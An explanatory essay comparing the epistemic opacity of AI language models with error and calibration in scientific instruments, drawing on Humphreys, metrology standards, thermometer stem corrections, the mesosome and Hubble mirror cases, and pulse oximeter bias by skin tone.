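# The epistemic opacity of AI systems compared with the errors of scientific instruments

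## What epistemic opacity and measurement error mean

An AI system is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about how it works that affects whether its output is right. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys introduced the term for computer simulations, and writers on AI have since adopted it. Scientific instruments raise a related problem, since a thermometer can also give a wrong reading and few of its users could explain how it works. But metrology, the science of measurement, has well-tested methods for estimating how wrong a reading is likely to be, and it is an open question how many of them apply to AI systems.

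Suppose a chemist puts a digital thermometer into water at 20.0 °C and it reads 20.8 °C. She can check the reading by stirring the water and measuring again, putting a second thermometer beside the first, or moving the first into a mixture of ice and water, which is at 0 °C. If it reads 0.8 °C there, she has found a fault in the device and can make a fair guess about its readings at nearby temperatures.

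Now suppose she asks a chatbot for the melting point of gallium and gets 39.8 °C, when the correct figure is 29.8 °C. Checking a handbook will correct that error but give her almost no evidence about whether the chatbot's next answer, on indium, is correct. She can ask the chatbot how it arrived at 39.8, but its reply is another output of the same system and needs checking as much as the figure did.

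### Models, weights and training

The core of the chatbot is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Many electronic thermometers contain a very small one. It converts an electrical resistance *x* into a temperature *y* by a rule such as *y* = *a* + *bx*. The numbers *a* and *b* are the function's weights. The maker finds them by measuring the resistance at several known temperatures and choosing the values that bring the line closest to those points.

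Training an AI model is the same general kind of fitting on an enormous scale. A language model, the kind behind a chatbot, converts text into numbers and combines them with billions of weights to calculate a probability for every piece of text that might come next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the piece that actually came next in an existing document, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that piece more probable. It repeats this over a vast quantity of text. Developers usually then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. In use, the model produces one piece of text, adds it to the text so far, and runs again until the answer is complete. Most products pick each piece partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers.

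A person can say what each weight in the thermometer's rule does. The weight *a* shifts every reading by the same amount, and *b* stretches the scale. Training set all the weights of a language model, and nobody assigned them roles like these. No line of the program contains a fact such as the melting point of gallium.

### Humphreys's definitions

Humphreys (2004), in *Extending Ourselves*, drew a parallel between computation, which enlarges what people can model mathematically, and instruments, which enlarge what they can observe. He also saw opacity as a drawback of computation. In a passage quoted in *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021), he called the relation between a simulation's initial and final states opaque because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification".

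In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defined epistemic opacity for processes of any sort. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. He also defined a stronger notion, which he had not distinguished in 2004. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of these elements.

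Under the weaker definition, whether a process is opaque depends on the person and the time. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes the human computers who worked out large mathematical tables in revolutionary France, when the country was adopting the decimal system. Each of them needed to understand only a single step, so the whole process was opaque to each of them, but not, at least in principle, to the master mathematician who could check every step. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, points out that a person can study a process that is opaque to her today until it becomes transparent to her. He also argues that opacity comes in degrees, since two people may both lack full knowledge of a process while one knows far more about it than the other.

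The weaker notion, taken alone, excludes very little. When Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applied it to language models, a reader asked whether it also covered refrigerators and X-ray machines, since he had no idea how those worked. On the 2009 definition, they are opaque to him. The stronger notion excludes them, because he could learn how they work.

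Humphreys held that simulations are opaque in the stronger sense because the computer works too quickly, and through too intricate a series of steps, for any person or team to repeat or follow the work in practice. The same reasoning applies to language models. A model with 70 billion weights, which is no longer considered large, performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each piece of text it produces. A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need more than 4,000 years to follow the steps for a single piece. Schliesser likewise argues that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps in real time, and he doubts that they could always do so afterwards.

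Philosophers disagree about how essential opacity relates to ordinary opacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, last revised February 2026) reports Ramón Alvarado's view that essential opacity is different in kind because no agent with the same nature can overcome it. San Pedro treats it as a special case of ordinary opacity. The difference matters little to someone who has to use the output, because on either view more study will not remove the opacity, though replacing the process might. Humphreys allowed that if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that scientists now have to simulate, the opacity between model and application would disappear. "Essential" therefore describes a particular process in relation to a particular kind of knower, and a more transparent process may be able to answer the same question.

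### What counts as an epistemically relevant element

These definitions depend heavily on what counts as an "epistemically relevant element". Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader may regard a step as part of what justifies the theorem while another finds it so trivial that the proof could do without it. For the chemist's thermometer, the depth of the probe in the water is relevant, but the colour of the casing is not. For the chatbot's answer, the relevant elements include whether the training text contained a table with a misprint for gallium and whether the system looked anything up before it replied.

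Beisbart finds the phrase too vague for the use Humphreys makes of it. Knowing an element might mean knowing that it exists, what it does, or whether its result is correct. It is also unclear how finely to divide the process. If the elements of a climate simulation are large, such as the state of the modelled climate at each date, a scientist can know them all from the output, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, one may doubt that each is relevant, and not knowing irrelevant elements does not make the simulation opaque either. Beisbart also rejects the reply that relevance depends on the person's interests, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about it.

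Some of this vagueness disappears once the purpose is clear. For a person deciding whether to believe an output, an element is relevant if knowing about it should change how much she believes the output. This test works well for thermometers but is harder to apply to a language model's weights, because very many weights together produce an answer, and changing one would seldom alter it. A user who does not know which parts of her thermometer matter can ask the maker, but a language model's developer often does not know which groups of weights matter to a given answer any more than the user does. This lack of knowledge is a large part of the model's opacity.

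Beisbart also discusses a revised definition that Durán and Formanek proposed in 2018, on which a process is opaque when a person cannot survey all the steps of the justification. Beisbart takes this to mean that nobody can check the steps by hand. The definition suits simulations, whose steps are supposed to follow from equations that scientists chose in advance, better than it suits the gallium case. When the chatbot produced 39.8, the computer almost certainly did the arithmetic correctly. A person with thousands of years to check every operation could confirm them all and still have the wrong melting point. Beisbart's own proposal, that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise, fits AI systems better.

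### The vocabulary of measurement error

Metrologists have an agreed vocabulary for the ways a reading can be wrong. It comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. The third edition dates from 2008, with minor corrections in 2012. A draft of the fourth, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), was open to a vote by national standards bodies between April and July 2026.

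The error of a reading is its difference from a reference value, ideally the true one. Metrologists split it into two parts, according to what happens when someone measures the same thing again under the same conditions. Random error is the part that, in JCGM's definition, "varies in an unpredictable manner": the display flickers between 20.7 and 20.9. Systematic error is the part that stays constant or varies predictably, as when the thermometer reads 0.8 °C too high every time. If *T* is the true temperature, *s* the systematic error and *r* the random error, then reading number *i* is

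*x*ᵢ = *T* + *s* + *r*ᵢ

Averaging many readings shrinks the random part, provided that the random errors are independent and centre on zero. The scatter falls with the square root of the number of readings, so if single readings have a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the average of 100 readings has one of 0.02 °C. The term *s* is the same in every reading, so averaging does not change it. The chemist gets a steady figure that is still 0.8 °C too high. The National Cancer Institute's *Types of Measurement Error*, written for researchers who ask people what they eat, notes that repeating a questionnaire does not reduce systematic error either. For example, someone who never counts her snacks will leave them out every time.

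Chatbot answers can contain both random and systematic errors. If ten attempts at the gallium question give ten different figures, much of the error is random. But if nine of them give the same wrong figure, 39.8, the error is largely systematic, and taking the most common answer won't remove it.

Readings alone do not reveal a systematic error. A course text from Iowa State University explains that seeing the pattern in an error requires some knowledge of what the true value should be. The text adds that the boundary between systematic and random error depends largely on what people know. Scatter that looks random may turn out to follow the heating in the laboratory, which makes it predictable from then on. So the classification of errors, like opacity, depends partly on the person and the time. JCGM accepts this when it notes that a systematic error and its causes can be known or unknown,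 and that a correction can compensate for a known one.

Drift is a change over time in an instrument's readings that comes from the instrument itself. JCGM excludes changes in the thing measured and in any recognised outside influence. A thermometer that shows 0.1 °C in an ice bath in January and 0.4 °C in the same bath in December has drifted. Drift can also happen within minutes. *Drift*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names heat build-up in the instrument as a frequent cause in devices that compare one object with another. An AI model with fixed weights does not wear or warm up in this sense, but a company can replace the model overnight without changing the product's name.

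A reference standard is the trusted value against which someone checks a reading. Examples are the ice bath and a thermometer that a national laboratory has certified. Instrument calibration uses such standards, and JCGM defines it in two steps. First, the chemist compares the thermometer's readings with the standard's values, accounting for the uncertainty in both. Then she uses the relation she has found to turn later readings into results, for instance by subtracting 0.8 °C. Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" to mean the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right, which is more safely called "confidence calibration".

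An instrument also has an operating range. JCGM defines rated operating conditions as those that must hold for the instrument to perform as designed. They generally limit both the quantity measured and anything else that influences the reading. For example, a maker might rate a thermometer for liquids between −10 and 110 °C, in rooms between 5 and 40 °C. An AI system's design seldom specifies which questions the system should get right, so its operating range is more usefully defined as the conditions under which someone has shown that it works to a stated accuracy.

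This vocabulary was developed for quantities, and many AI outputs are not quantities. A program that classifies a mole as benign or malignant returns a label. Labels have no order or distance between them, so one cannot correct a wrong label by subtracting a fixed amount. Metrologists have been giving such cases more attention, and the 2026 draft has a new chapter on "nominal properties", with terms such as "examination calibration" and "examination uncertainty" alongside the older ones for measurement. Neither set of terms fits a paragraph of chatbot advice well, because the advice may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next.

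### Reliability, evidence of reliability, and understanding

People who call an AI system opaque often treat three questions as one: whether it is reliable, whether anyone can show that it is, and whether anyone understands why.

A system's reliability does not depend on what anyone knows about it. An unlabelled thermometer may be accurate to a hundredth of a degree even if nobody has tested it. A chemist gets evidence of its reliability by calibrating it, and cannot get that evidence from the reputation of the physics behind it. Symons and Alvarado, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, apply this to computer simulations. They argue that trust in the experts and their mathematics does not automatically extend to the machine they build, just as trusting the rules of mathematics does not show that a particular person is a good mathematician. The machine's reliability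 needs its own evidence.

How well people understand an instrument is also separate from how reliable it is. Instrument makers of the early eighteenth century could produce thermometers that agreed closely with one another, well before physicists had a settled theory of heat. Conversely, a user who sees a gap in the liquid column of a glass thermometer knows exactly why its readings are wrong.

Humphreys's definition concerns knowledge, so it does not correspond exactly to any of the three. A developer can have every weight of a model on file and still have no idea why the model gets gallium wrong. Opacity also does not imply unreliability. According to reliabilism, a school of epistemology, a process can be reliable even when a person cannot know the reasons for its reliability. Opacity mainly limits the evidence that a device works. Looking inside the device is one way to show this, and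 when that is not possible, the case for relying on it has to come from its record on cases where somebody already has the right answer. Philosophers dispute whether such a record can be enough.

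## How errors in thermometers and microscopes are found and corrected

The standard routine for handling a thermometer's errors involves both looking inside the device and testing it from outside. A chemist states exactly what quantity she wants to measure and lists whatever could make the reading differ from it. She then calibrates the thermometer, corrects the errors she knows about, and gives a figure for the remaining uncertainty. The international reference for this routine is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), usually called the GUM after its subtitle, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*.

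The Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM) distinguishes uncertainty from error. Nobody knows the exact error of a result, but its uncertainty is the spread of values that someone could reasonably assign to the quantity given what they know. A result can therefore be very close to the true value and still have a large uncertainty, or be badly wrong with a small uncertainty if nobody has noticed a systematic effect.

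JCGM allows two ways of estimating an uncertainty. One is to repeat the measurement and calculate the standard deviation of the results. The other is to use other information, such as a calibration certificate or a maker's specification. If the maker says only that a reading is within 0.1 °C of the true temperature, and every value in that range seems equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.1/√3, or about 0.06 °C. Both methods produce a standard deviation, which JCGM calls a "standard uncertainty", so estimates from the two can be combined.

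### A mercury thermometer in hot oil

Suppose the chemist wants to measure the temperature of a bath of hot oil with a long mercury thermometer. The oil is hotter beside the heater than at the wall, so "the temperature of the oil" is too vague. She settles on the temperature of the stirred oil around the bulb when she takes the reading.

*Maintenance, Validation, and Recalibration of Liquid-in-Glass Thermometers* (Cross, Miller and colleagues, 2009) lists five known causes of drift: the bulb changes volume, the glass of the narrow tube changes or cracks, the liquid column separates, foreign material moves in the tube, or the liquid degrades. Each cause has its own check. A gap in the column is visible under a magnifier, and cooling the bulb will often rejoin the mercury. A thermometer with a chip of glass or a brownish residue in the tube should be taken out of service. Changes in the bulb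 are too small to see, but they alter the reading in an ice bath.

Errors also come from how a thermometer is used. Mercury can stick to the glass as it falls, so staff at NIST tap the thermometer gently before reading it in ice. They also read the scale through a telescope set at right angles to the stem, because looking at it from an angle shifts the apparent level of the mercury.

To calibrate a glass thermometer, NIST puts it in a stirred bath beside a platinum resistance thermometer, which serves as the reference standard. Staff read the platinum thermometer three times and the glass one twice at each temperature. The difference between the averages is the correction for that point on the scale.

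Users need not repeat the full calibration every year. In an example from Cross and colleagues, a thermometer originally had corrections of −0.05 °C at the ice point and +0.22 °C at 100 °C. When the ice-point correction later changes to −0.10 °C, the user can lower the correction at 100 °C by the same 0.05 °C, to +0.17 °C, without heating the thermometer. This works because nearly all the mercury is in the bulb, so a change in the bulb's volume moves the column by about the same amount all along the scale.

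The single check in ice has limits, and the physics of the thermometer explains most of them. Near 300 °C the tube begins to change, so the errors no longer shift together. Cross and colleagues accept the single check for mercury thermometers used up to 200 °C and recommend full recalibration above that. They do not recommend the single check for thermometers filled with organic liquids, because they had too little research on them. According to the philosopher Eamon Duede, belief in instruments rests on this kind of knowledge of how they work. Without it, a good reading in ice would be little evidence that the thermometer is accurate at other temperatures.

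### The stem correction

The chemist's thermometer has a scale made for total immersion, which means that the mercury column should be in the liquid almost to its top. Her bath is shallow, and 100 degrees' worth of the column stands in the air above the oil. The mercury there is cooler than the mercury in the bulb, so it has expanded less and the reading is too low. The amount to add is

correction = *k* × *n* × (*T* − *t*)

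where *n* is the length of the exposed column in degrees of the scale, *T* the temperature of the bulb and *t* the average temperature of the exposed column. The coefficient *k* is the amount by which mercury expands more than the surrounding glass for each degree. Cooling a column *n* degrees long by one degree shortens it by *k* × *n* degrees on the scale, and this column is *T* − *t* degrees too cool.

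NIST accepts a *k* of 0.00016 per °C for a mercury thermometer when the user does not know the type of glass. If the oil is at 150 °C and the exposed column averages 30 °C, the correction is

0.00016 × 100 × (150 − 30) = 1.92 °C

The thermometer therefore reads about 148.08 °C. The chemist doesn't know *T*, so she first uses the reading in its place, which gives a correction of 1.89 °C and a temperature of 149.97 °C. Putting that temperature into the formula gives a correction of 1.92 °C, and further rounds change almost nothing.

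The correction itself has errors. In NIST's table, *k* at these temperatures is 0.000158 for "normal" glass and 0.000164 for borosilicate, so the correction would be 1.90 or 1.97 °C depending on the glass. The temperature of the exposed column matters more. If the chemist assumes it is 30 °C and it is actually 40 °C, her correction is 0.16 °C too large. NIST prefers to measure this temperature with a faden thermometer, whose long, thin bulb lies alongside the exposed column and measures its average temperature. A small ordinary thermometer hung halfway up the column is usually less reliable. The chemist has to repeat the measurement at each use, because a draught can change the stem's temperature even when nobody has moved the thermometer.

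### The uncertainty budget

Once she has made the correction, the chemist lists what she is still unsure about. Suppose she knows the type of glass and arrives at these figures:

| Source of uncertainty | How she estimates it | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration of the thermometer | From the calibration certificate | 0.05 °C |
| Reading the scale | From the spread of repeated readings | 0.03 °C |
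| Stem correction | From an uncertainty of 2.5 °C in the stem's temperature | 0.04 °C |

If the three are independent, she squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

√(0.05² + 0.03² + 0.04²) = √0.0050 ≈ 0.07 °C

Simple addition, which is correct for errors that always rise and fall together, would give 0.12 °C. That is too high here because independent errors partly cancel. Cross and colleagues use the same rule for a thermometer that someone has rechecked in ice, combining the uncertainty of the original calibration with the scatter of the original ice readings and the scatter of the new ones.

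Scientists often double the combined uncertainty to get a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The chemist would then report 150.0 °C, give or take 0.14 °C. She can also use the budget to see where better equipment would help. Halving the calibration uncertainty would reduce the total to 0.056 °C, while reading the scale perfectly would reduce it only to 0.064 °C.

All of this depends on a complete list. If the chemist had never heard of the stem effect, she would have omitted both the correction and the third row of the table. Her combined uncertainty would have fallen to 0.06 °C, even though her result would have been almost 2 °C too low. The arithmetic cannot reveal a missing row. JCGM assumes that the person measuring has made every effort to find the significant systematic effects.

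Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, writes that the classical view of measurement assumes a fixed relation, justified by physics, between what an instrument detects and the quantity it reports. It also assumes that people can calibrate the instrument and describe its uncertainty in stable terms such as noise, bias and limited resolution. The mercury thermometer meets these conditions about as well as any device does.

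### The microscope's resolution and the grid

Users calibrate a microscope for measuring length in much the same way. They look at a slide with a ruled scale, often one millimetre divided into 100 parts, and compare it with a second scale in the eyepiece. If 100 eyepiece divisions cover 250 micrometres of the slide, each division stands for 2.5 micrometres at that magnification.

But biologists often want to know whether a structure exists at all, and for that question a length scale is no help. The first thing to establish is whether the microscope could show such a structure. In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe worked out the smallest spacing that a light microscope can resolve:

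*d* = λ / (2 × NA)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The finer the detail in a specimen, the wider the angle at which it spreads light, and if the lens misses this light, the detail is absent from the image. For green light of 550 nanometres, the limit is about 196 nanometres with a very good oil-immersion lens (NA 1.4) and about 290 nanometres with a dry lens (NA 0.95). A bacterium one or two thousand nanometres long is easily visible, but the ribosomes inside it, at 20 to 25 nanometres, are too small to resolve.

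Greater magnification only enlarges the blur caused by diffraction, and averaging many images doesn't remove it. This limit on resolution is still much easier to deal with than most errors, because the user can calculate it beforehand from the colour of the light and a number printed on the lens, and so knows which details will be too fine to make out. Since the 1990s, physicists have found ways around the limit for fluorescent specimens, for instance by making neighbouring molecules glow at different times, and three of them shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

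A detail above the limit may still be an artefact, meaning something that the method of observation has produced. The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed this problem in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), where one of his arguments uses the small metal grids on which microscopists mount specimens. A technician draws a grid in ink, with a letter in each square, shrinks the drawing photographically until it is too small to read, and deposits metal in that pattern. A microscope then shows the same squares and letters as the drawing. Hacking thought it absurd to suppose that the grid really had some other shape, since people had made it in this shape and several kinds of microscope showed it.

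The grid serves as a reference standard for shape. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who doubts that science gives us knowledge of unobservable things, objected that the argument assumes what it should prove. Saying that we made the grid in that shape assumes that the shrinking worked, which nobody can check with the naked eye. The objection has some force if the argument is meant to convince a thoroughgoing sceptic. A working microscopist has less reason to worry, because the shrinking follows ordinary optics that she can check at every size she can see. A more practical difficulty is that a metal grid is much simpler than a cell, and a microscope that shows the grid correctly may still produce a misleading image of a badly prepared cell.

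In a separate argument about biological specimens, Hacking discussed small dense bodies that an electron microscope showed in blood platelets. Biologists put the same platelets, on a lettered grid, under a fluorescence microscope and saw the bodies in the same places on the grid. The two instruments depend on quite different physical processes, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if both had produced the same false pattern. This is a good argument as long as the methods are independent, including in how people prepare the specimen.

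### The mesosome

From the 1950s, electron microscopists saw folded pockets of membrane inside bacteria and came to call these pockets mesosomes. Biologists proposed that mesosomes helped the cell to divide, copy its DNA or produce energy. Researchers in many laboratories saw them, so a single faulty microscope or careless technician could not explain the observations.

Bacteria had to be fixed with chemicals, dried, set in resin and sliced before they could be viewed in the vacuum of an electron microscope. During the 1970s and early 1980s, more researchers froze the cells very quickly instead. They found few or no mesosomes, the membrane folds seen in chemically treated cells, and most biologists concluded that the chemical treatment had created them. The microscopes had correctly shown folds that were in the prepared specimens but not in the living cells.

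The many earlier sightings were weaker evidence than they seemed, because most of them relied on the same preparation step, which caused the error. The error was systematic, and only a change in the preparation revealed it.

Historians and philosophers disagree about how microscopists reached their conclusion about mesosomes. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that comparing independent methods did not settle the matter, because researchers argued about which preparation damaged the cells. Sylvia Culp replied that the body of evidence from different techniques eventually counted clearly against mesosomes. Even on her account, researchers took many years to trace the error, although they had carried out every step of the procedure themselves.

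### The Hubble mirror

After the Hubble Space Telescope was launched in April 1990, its images of stars had a small bright centre surrounded by a wide blur. Only about 15% of a star's light fell in the centre, where the designers had expected about 70%. Astronomers recognised the pattern as spherical aberration, which occurs when the inner and outer parts of a mirror focus light at different distances.

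NASA appointed a board under Lew Allen, the director of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to find the cause. The board's report of November 1990 traced the flaw to the null corrector, a device with two small mirrors and a lens that the manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had used to check the mirror's shape during polishing. The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of position. Technicians had meant to set the spacing by reflecting light from the end of a metal rod, but the light reflected from a cap on the rod instead. As a result, they polished the mirror very accurately to the wrong shape, leaving it too flat by about 2 micrometres at the edge.

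Two other pieces of test equipment had shown signs of the error before launch. The manufacturer's staff discounted both because they wrongly considered the null corrector more accurate. It was the most precise instrument, but they had not independently checked its accuracy.

Once people understood the flaw, it was unusually easy to correct, because it was the same in every image and investigators could measure it from the images and from the null corrector, which had stayed in place at the factory. In December 1993 astronauts fitted a new camera and a set of small mirrors with the opposite error built in. The two errors cancelled, and Hubble's images came close to the quality originally planned without anyone having to replace or repolish the main mirror.

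### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Each correction so far has relied on a good theory of the instrument, but thermometry began without one. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes the difficulty in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer with an evenly spaced scale is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To test this, someone would have to compare the mercury's volume with the true temperature, which would require a thermometer they already trusted.

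In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the "real" temperature. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, two thermometers of that type must agree at every temperature. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass failed this test. They were all set to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, but differed by several degrees near 350 °C. Thermometers that measured temperature by the pressure of air agreed much better, even when he changed the density of the air inside. He took air as his standard and left open whether it expanded or gained pressure in exact proportion to real temperature.

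Regnault's test could rule out an instrument, but one that passed could still be wrong, since all air thermometers might have shared an error. In 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. Physicists needed years more to connect it to actual thermometers, and when they did, they found that Regnault's air thermometers had needed only small corrections. Chang sees this as part of a general pattern in which scientists use an imperfect standard to learn enough to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

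Regnault's work suggests that people can improve a device without first understanding it. He made considerable progress by comparing the readings of different thermometers. But these all measured one quantity on one scale, and he could put them in the same bath at whatever temperature he chose.

### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

Users of the pulse oximeter, a more recent instrument, relied on outside testing that missed a serious error for years. The device clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries from the amount of each colour that the pulsing blood absorbs. It converts these measurements into a percentage using a curve that makers fit to data from volunteers, whose oxygen levels they lower in a laboratory while testing samples of their arterial blood. Physics explains why such a curve should exist, but its exact shape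 depends on the people in the study.

Makers summarise accuracy as a root mean square error, a kind of average distance between the oximeter's readings and the blood tests. The limit is usually about 3 percentage points. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 2013, a study needed at least two participants with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Suppose a study has twelve people, ten with a typical error of 1.5 points and two with dark skin whose readings are always 4 points too high. The overall error is √((10 × 1.5² + 2 × 4²)/12), or about 2.1 points, so the device passes despite its larger error for the two participants with dark skin.

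Accounts differ on when researchers first noticed the problem. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* gives 2005 as the date of the first report of overly high readings in healthy dark-skinned volunteers. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* relays a statement by Michael Lipnick and other specialists that reports of poorer performance go back nearly 40 years. Either way, the evidence was published at least fifteen years before it had much effect on practice.

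A short study by Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2020, changed this. They used hospital records in which a patient had both an oximeter reading and an arterial blood test. They looked for cases where the oximeter showed a reassuring 92 to 96% but the blood test showed less than 88%, which they called occult hypoxemia. According to Physician's Weekly (2021), the first of their two groups had 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients who had received oxygen at the Michigan hospital between January and July 2020, and the second had 37,308 pairs from 7,342 White and 1,050 Black patients. Healio's *Pulse oximeter readings more likely to be inaccurate in Black vs white* (2020) reports that the second group came from intensive care units at 178 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

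In Michigan, the blood test showed low oxygen in 12% of cases where Black patients had reassuring readings and 4% of cases where White patients did. In the larger group, the figures were 17% and 6% (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020). The rate was about three times as high for Black patients in two separate sets of records.

The study had limitations. Sjoding's team used the race that patients reported, which is only a rough guide to skin colour. They also pooled oximeters from different makers, and *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* criticises them for drawing conclusions about oximeters in general from the pooled data. Daniel Martin and colleagues in Britain have since addressed both problems. They tested five named models on 903 critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units, and HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color*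 (2026) notes that they measured each patient's skin tone with a spectrophotometer. All five models gave higher readings for darker skin.

The average difference in the British study was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Its effect on decisions was much larger, because doctors act on thresholds. HealthDay's *Higher Peripheral Oxygen Saturation Measures Seen With Darker Skin Tone* (2026) gives the share of cases in which the oximeter read above 94% although the true level was 92% or less. Across the five models, this share ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for patients with lighter skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for those with darker skin.

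The same study gives reasons to doubt that doctors could correct for darker skin by subtracting a fixed amount, as the chemist does with her thermometer. The size of the effect varied by model, and all five models read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high. Poor circulation in the finger also affects the reading, and a panel advising the FDA in 2022 thought that this and other factors explained part of the difference between patients.

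It is less clear how much harm the error has caused. The review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found that Black patients probably have undetected low oxygen more often than White patients, but that the evidence on their clinical outcomes was too limited for firm conclusions.

The FDA warned doctors and patients about the problem in February 2021, and in January 2025 it published draft recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). Makers would test each new device on at least 150 healthy people, at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone bands, and collect at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter and blood readings. They would also have to show that the device performs comparably across skin tones. They could not replace the volunteers with a simulated finger, which may not reproduce everything in a living body that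 affects the reading.

The recommendations were still a draft in October 2026, and the final version will not be binding. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had placed the final version on its second-tier list for the 2027 fiscal year, which covers documents it will publish if resources permit. Some makers have acted before the final version is out. Philips (2026) says that a sensor the FDA cleared in July varies in accuracy by less than 0.5% between groups with light and dark skin, though this is the company's own account and covers only oxygen levels of 85% and above.

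Researchers are still finding uses of the oximeter that the error affects. Sleep clinics often use an oximeter to judge how severe a patient's sleep apnea is, counting pauses in breathing by the drop in oxygen that follows. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, November 2026) reported that this method detected roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow measurements in Black participants than in White participants.

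## What users and developers can and cannot inspect in an AI system

The chemist could inspect her mercury thermometer with a magnifier, an ice bath and a list of five known causes of drift. Suppose she wants to inspect the chatbot that gave her 39.8 °C for gallium, and that it runs on Mistral Large 4, a language model that the French company Mistral AI released in October 2026. Anyone can download this model's weights, so she can inspect more than most chatbot users can. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish the weights of their main models.

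In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell described three obstacles to understanding an AI system. A company may keep the system's workings secret, a user may lack the skill to read what the company discloses, or the system may be so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even a skilled person with full access cannot follow it. Burrell illustrated the third obstacle with a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person would look for a loop or a horizontal bar, but the units inside the network did not divide the task this way. Disclosure removes secrecy, and a user can make up for a lack of skill by studying or by hiring an expert, but neither disclosure nor expertise helps much with scale and complexity.

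### The documents and the code

Mistral's documents describe a model with about a trillion weights that reads text and images and covers more than 160 languages. It can take in up to a million tokens (pieces of text such as short words or parts of longer ones) at once. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* also reports the company's claim that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, and notes that all the test results come from Mistral itself. The article adds that the company's documents do not specify how the model is classified under the EU's AI Act, which affects whether the Act's exemptions for freely licensed models apply.

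A good thermometer specification gives the maximum error for any reading within the operating range. The 96.6% figure covers one kind of request, and the chemist can infer nothing from it about melting points. The company's developers can run as many more tests as they like, but neither they nor the chemist can list every question the model answers correctly.

The code that runs a language model can be short. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy published a program of about 700 lines that runs Meta's Llama 2 models. It loads the weights, multiplies and adds numbers, and chooses the next token. A company's own software is longer because it has to serve many people at once and often adds filters, search tools and standing instructions. Developers can read all of this software, but users of a closed product cannot read any of it.

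In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a programmer can have about a program: knowing its algorithm (the high-level rules that turn an input into an output), knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the data. A person can have one of these without the others. Creel asks what remains hidden even from skilled people with access, so all three kinds fall under Burrell's last obstacle.

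People can fail to understand even code that they wrote line by line. Climate modellers join many smaller models together and add local patches to make the combined model run. After enough patches, they may no longer be able to state the overall algorithm. Creel also describes cosmologists who ran the same calculation with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that nobody in their field had noticed.

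The programs that run language models also depend on other people's code. Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, notes that standard machine-learning libraries calculate many mathematical functions only approximately, by methods that users normally do not see. Turning the calculation into code and running it on a physical computer slightly changes the results again. He finds much the same in measuring instruments, whose makers often only partly understand how a device works in detail, especially when it combines parts from several manufacturers.

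But a language model's code omits most of what determines its answers. As Creel notes, a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms. People wrote the one that adjusts the weights during training, and they can state it exactly. The other is the procedure the trained weights carry out when someone asks about gallium, and Creel concludes that people generally do not know it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, holds that they also do not know how the weights carry it out. Creel allows that in a sense they do, at least for smaller networks. The disagreement seems to depend on whether being able to trace every step counts as knowing how the weights carry out the procedure.

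### The weights, and how long it would take to check them

When the chemist downloads the weights, she gets the same enormous tables of numbers that the company's developers have, labeled by position in the network. Duede describes such a network as fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone can look up every weight and a computer can carry out every step. But in general, nobody can say what the numbers mean in terms of the things the model is about, the way the chemist can for the two weights in her digital thermometer.

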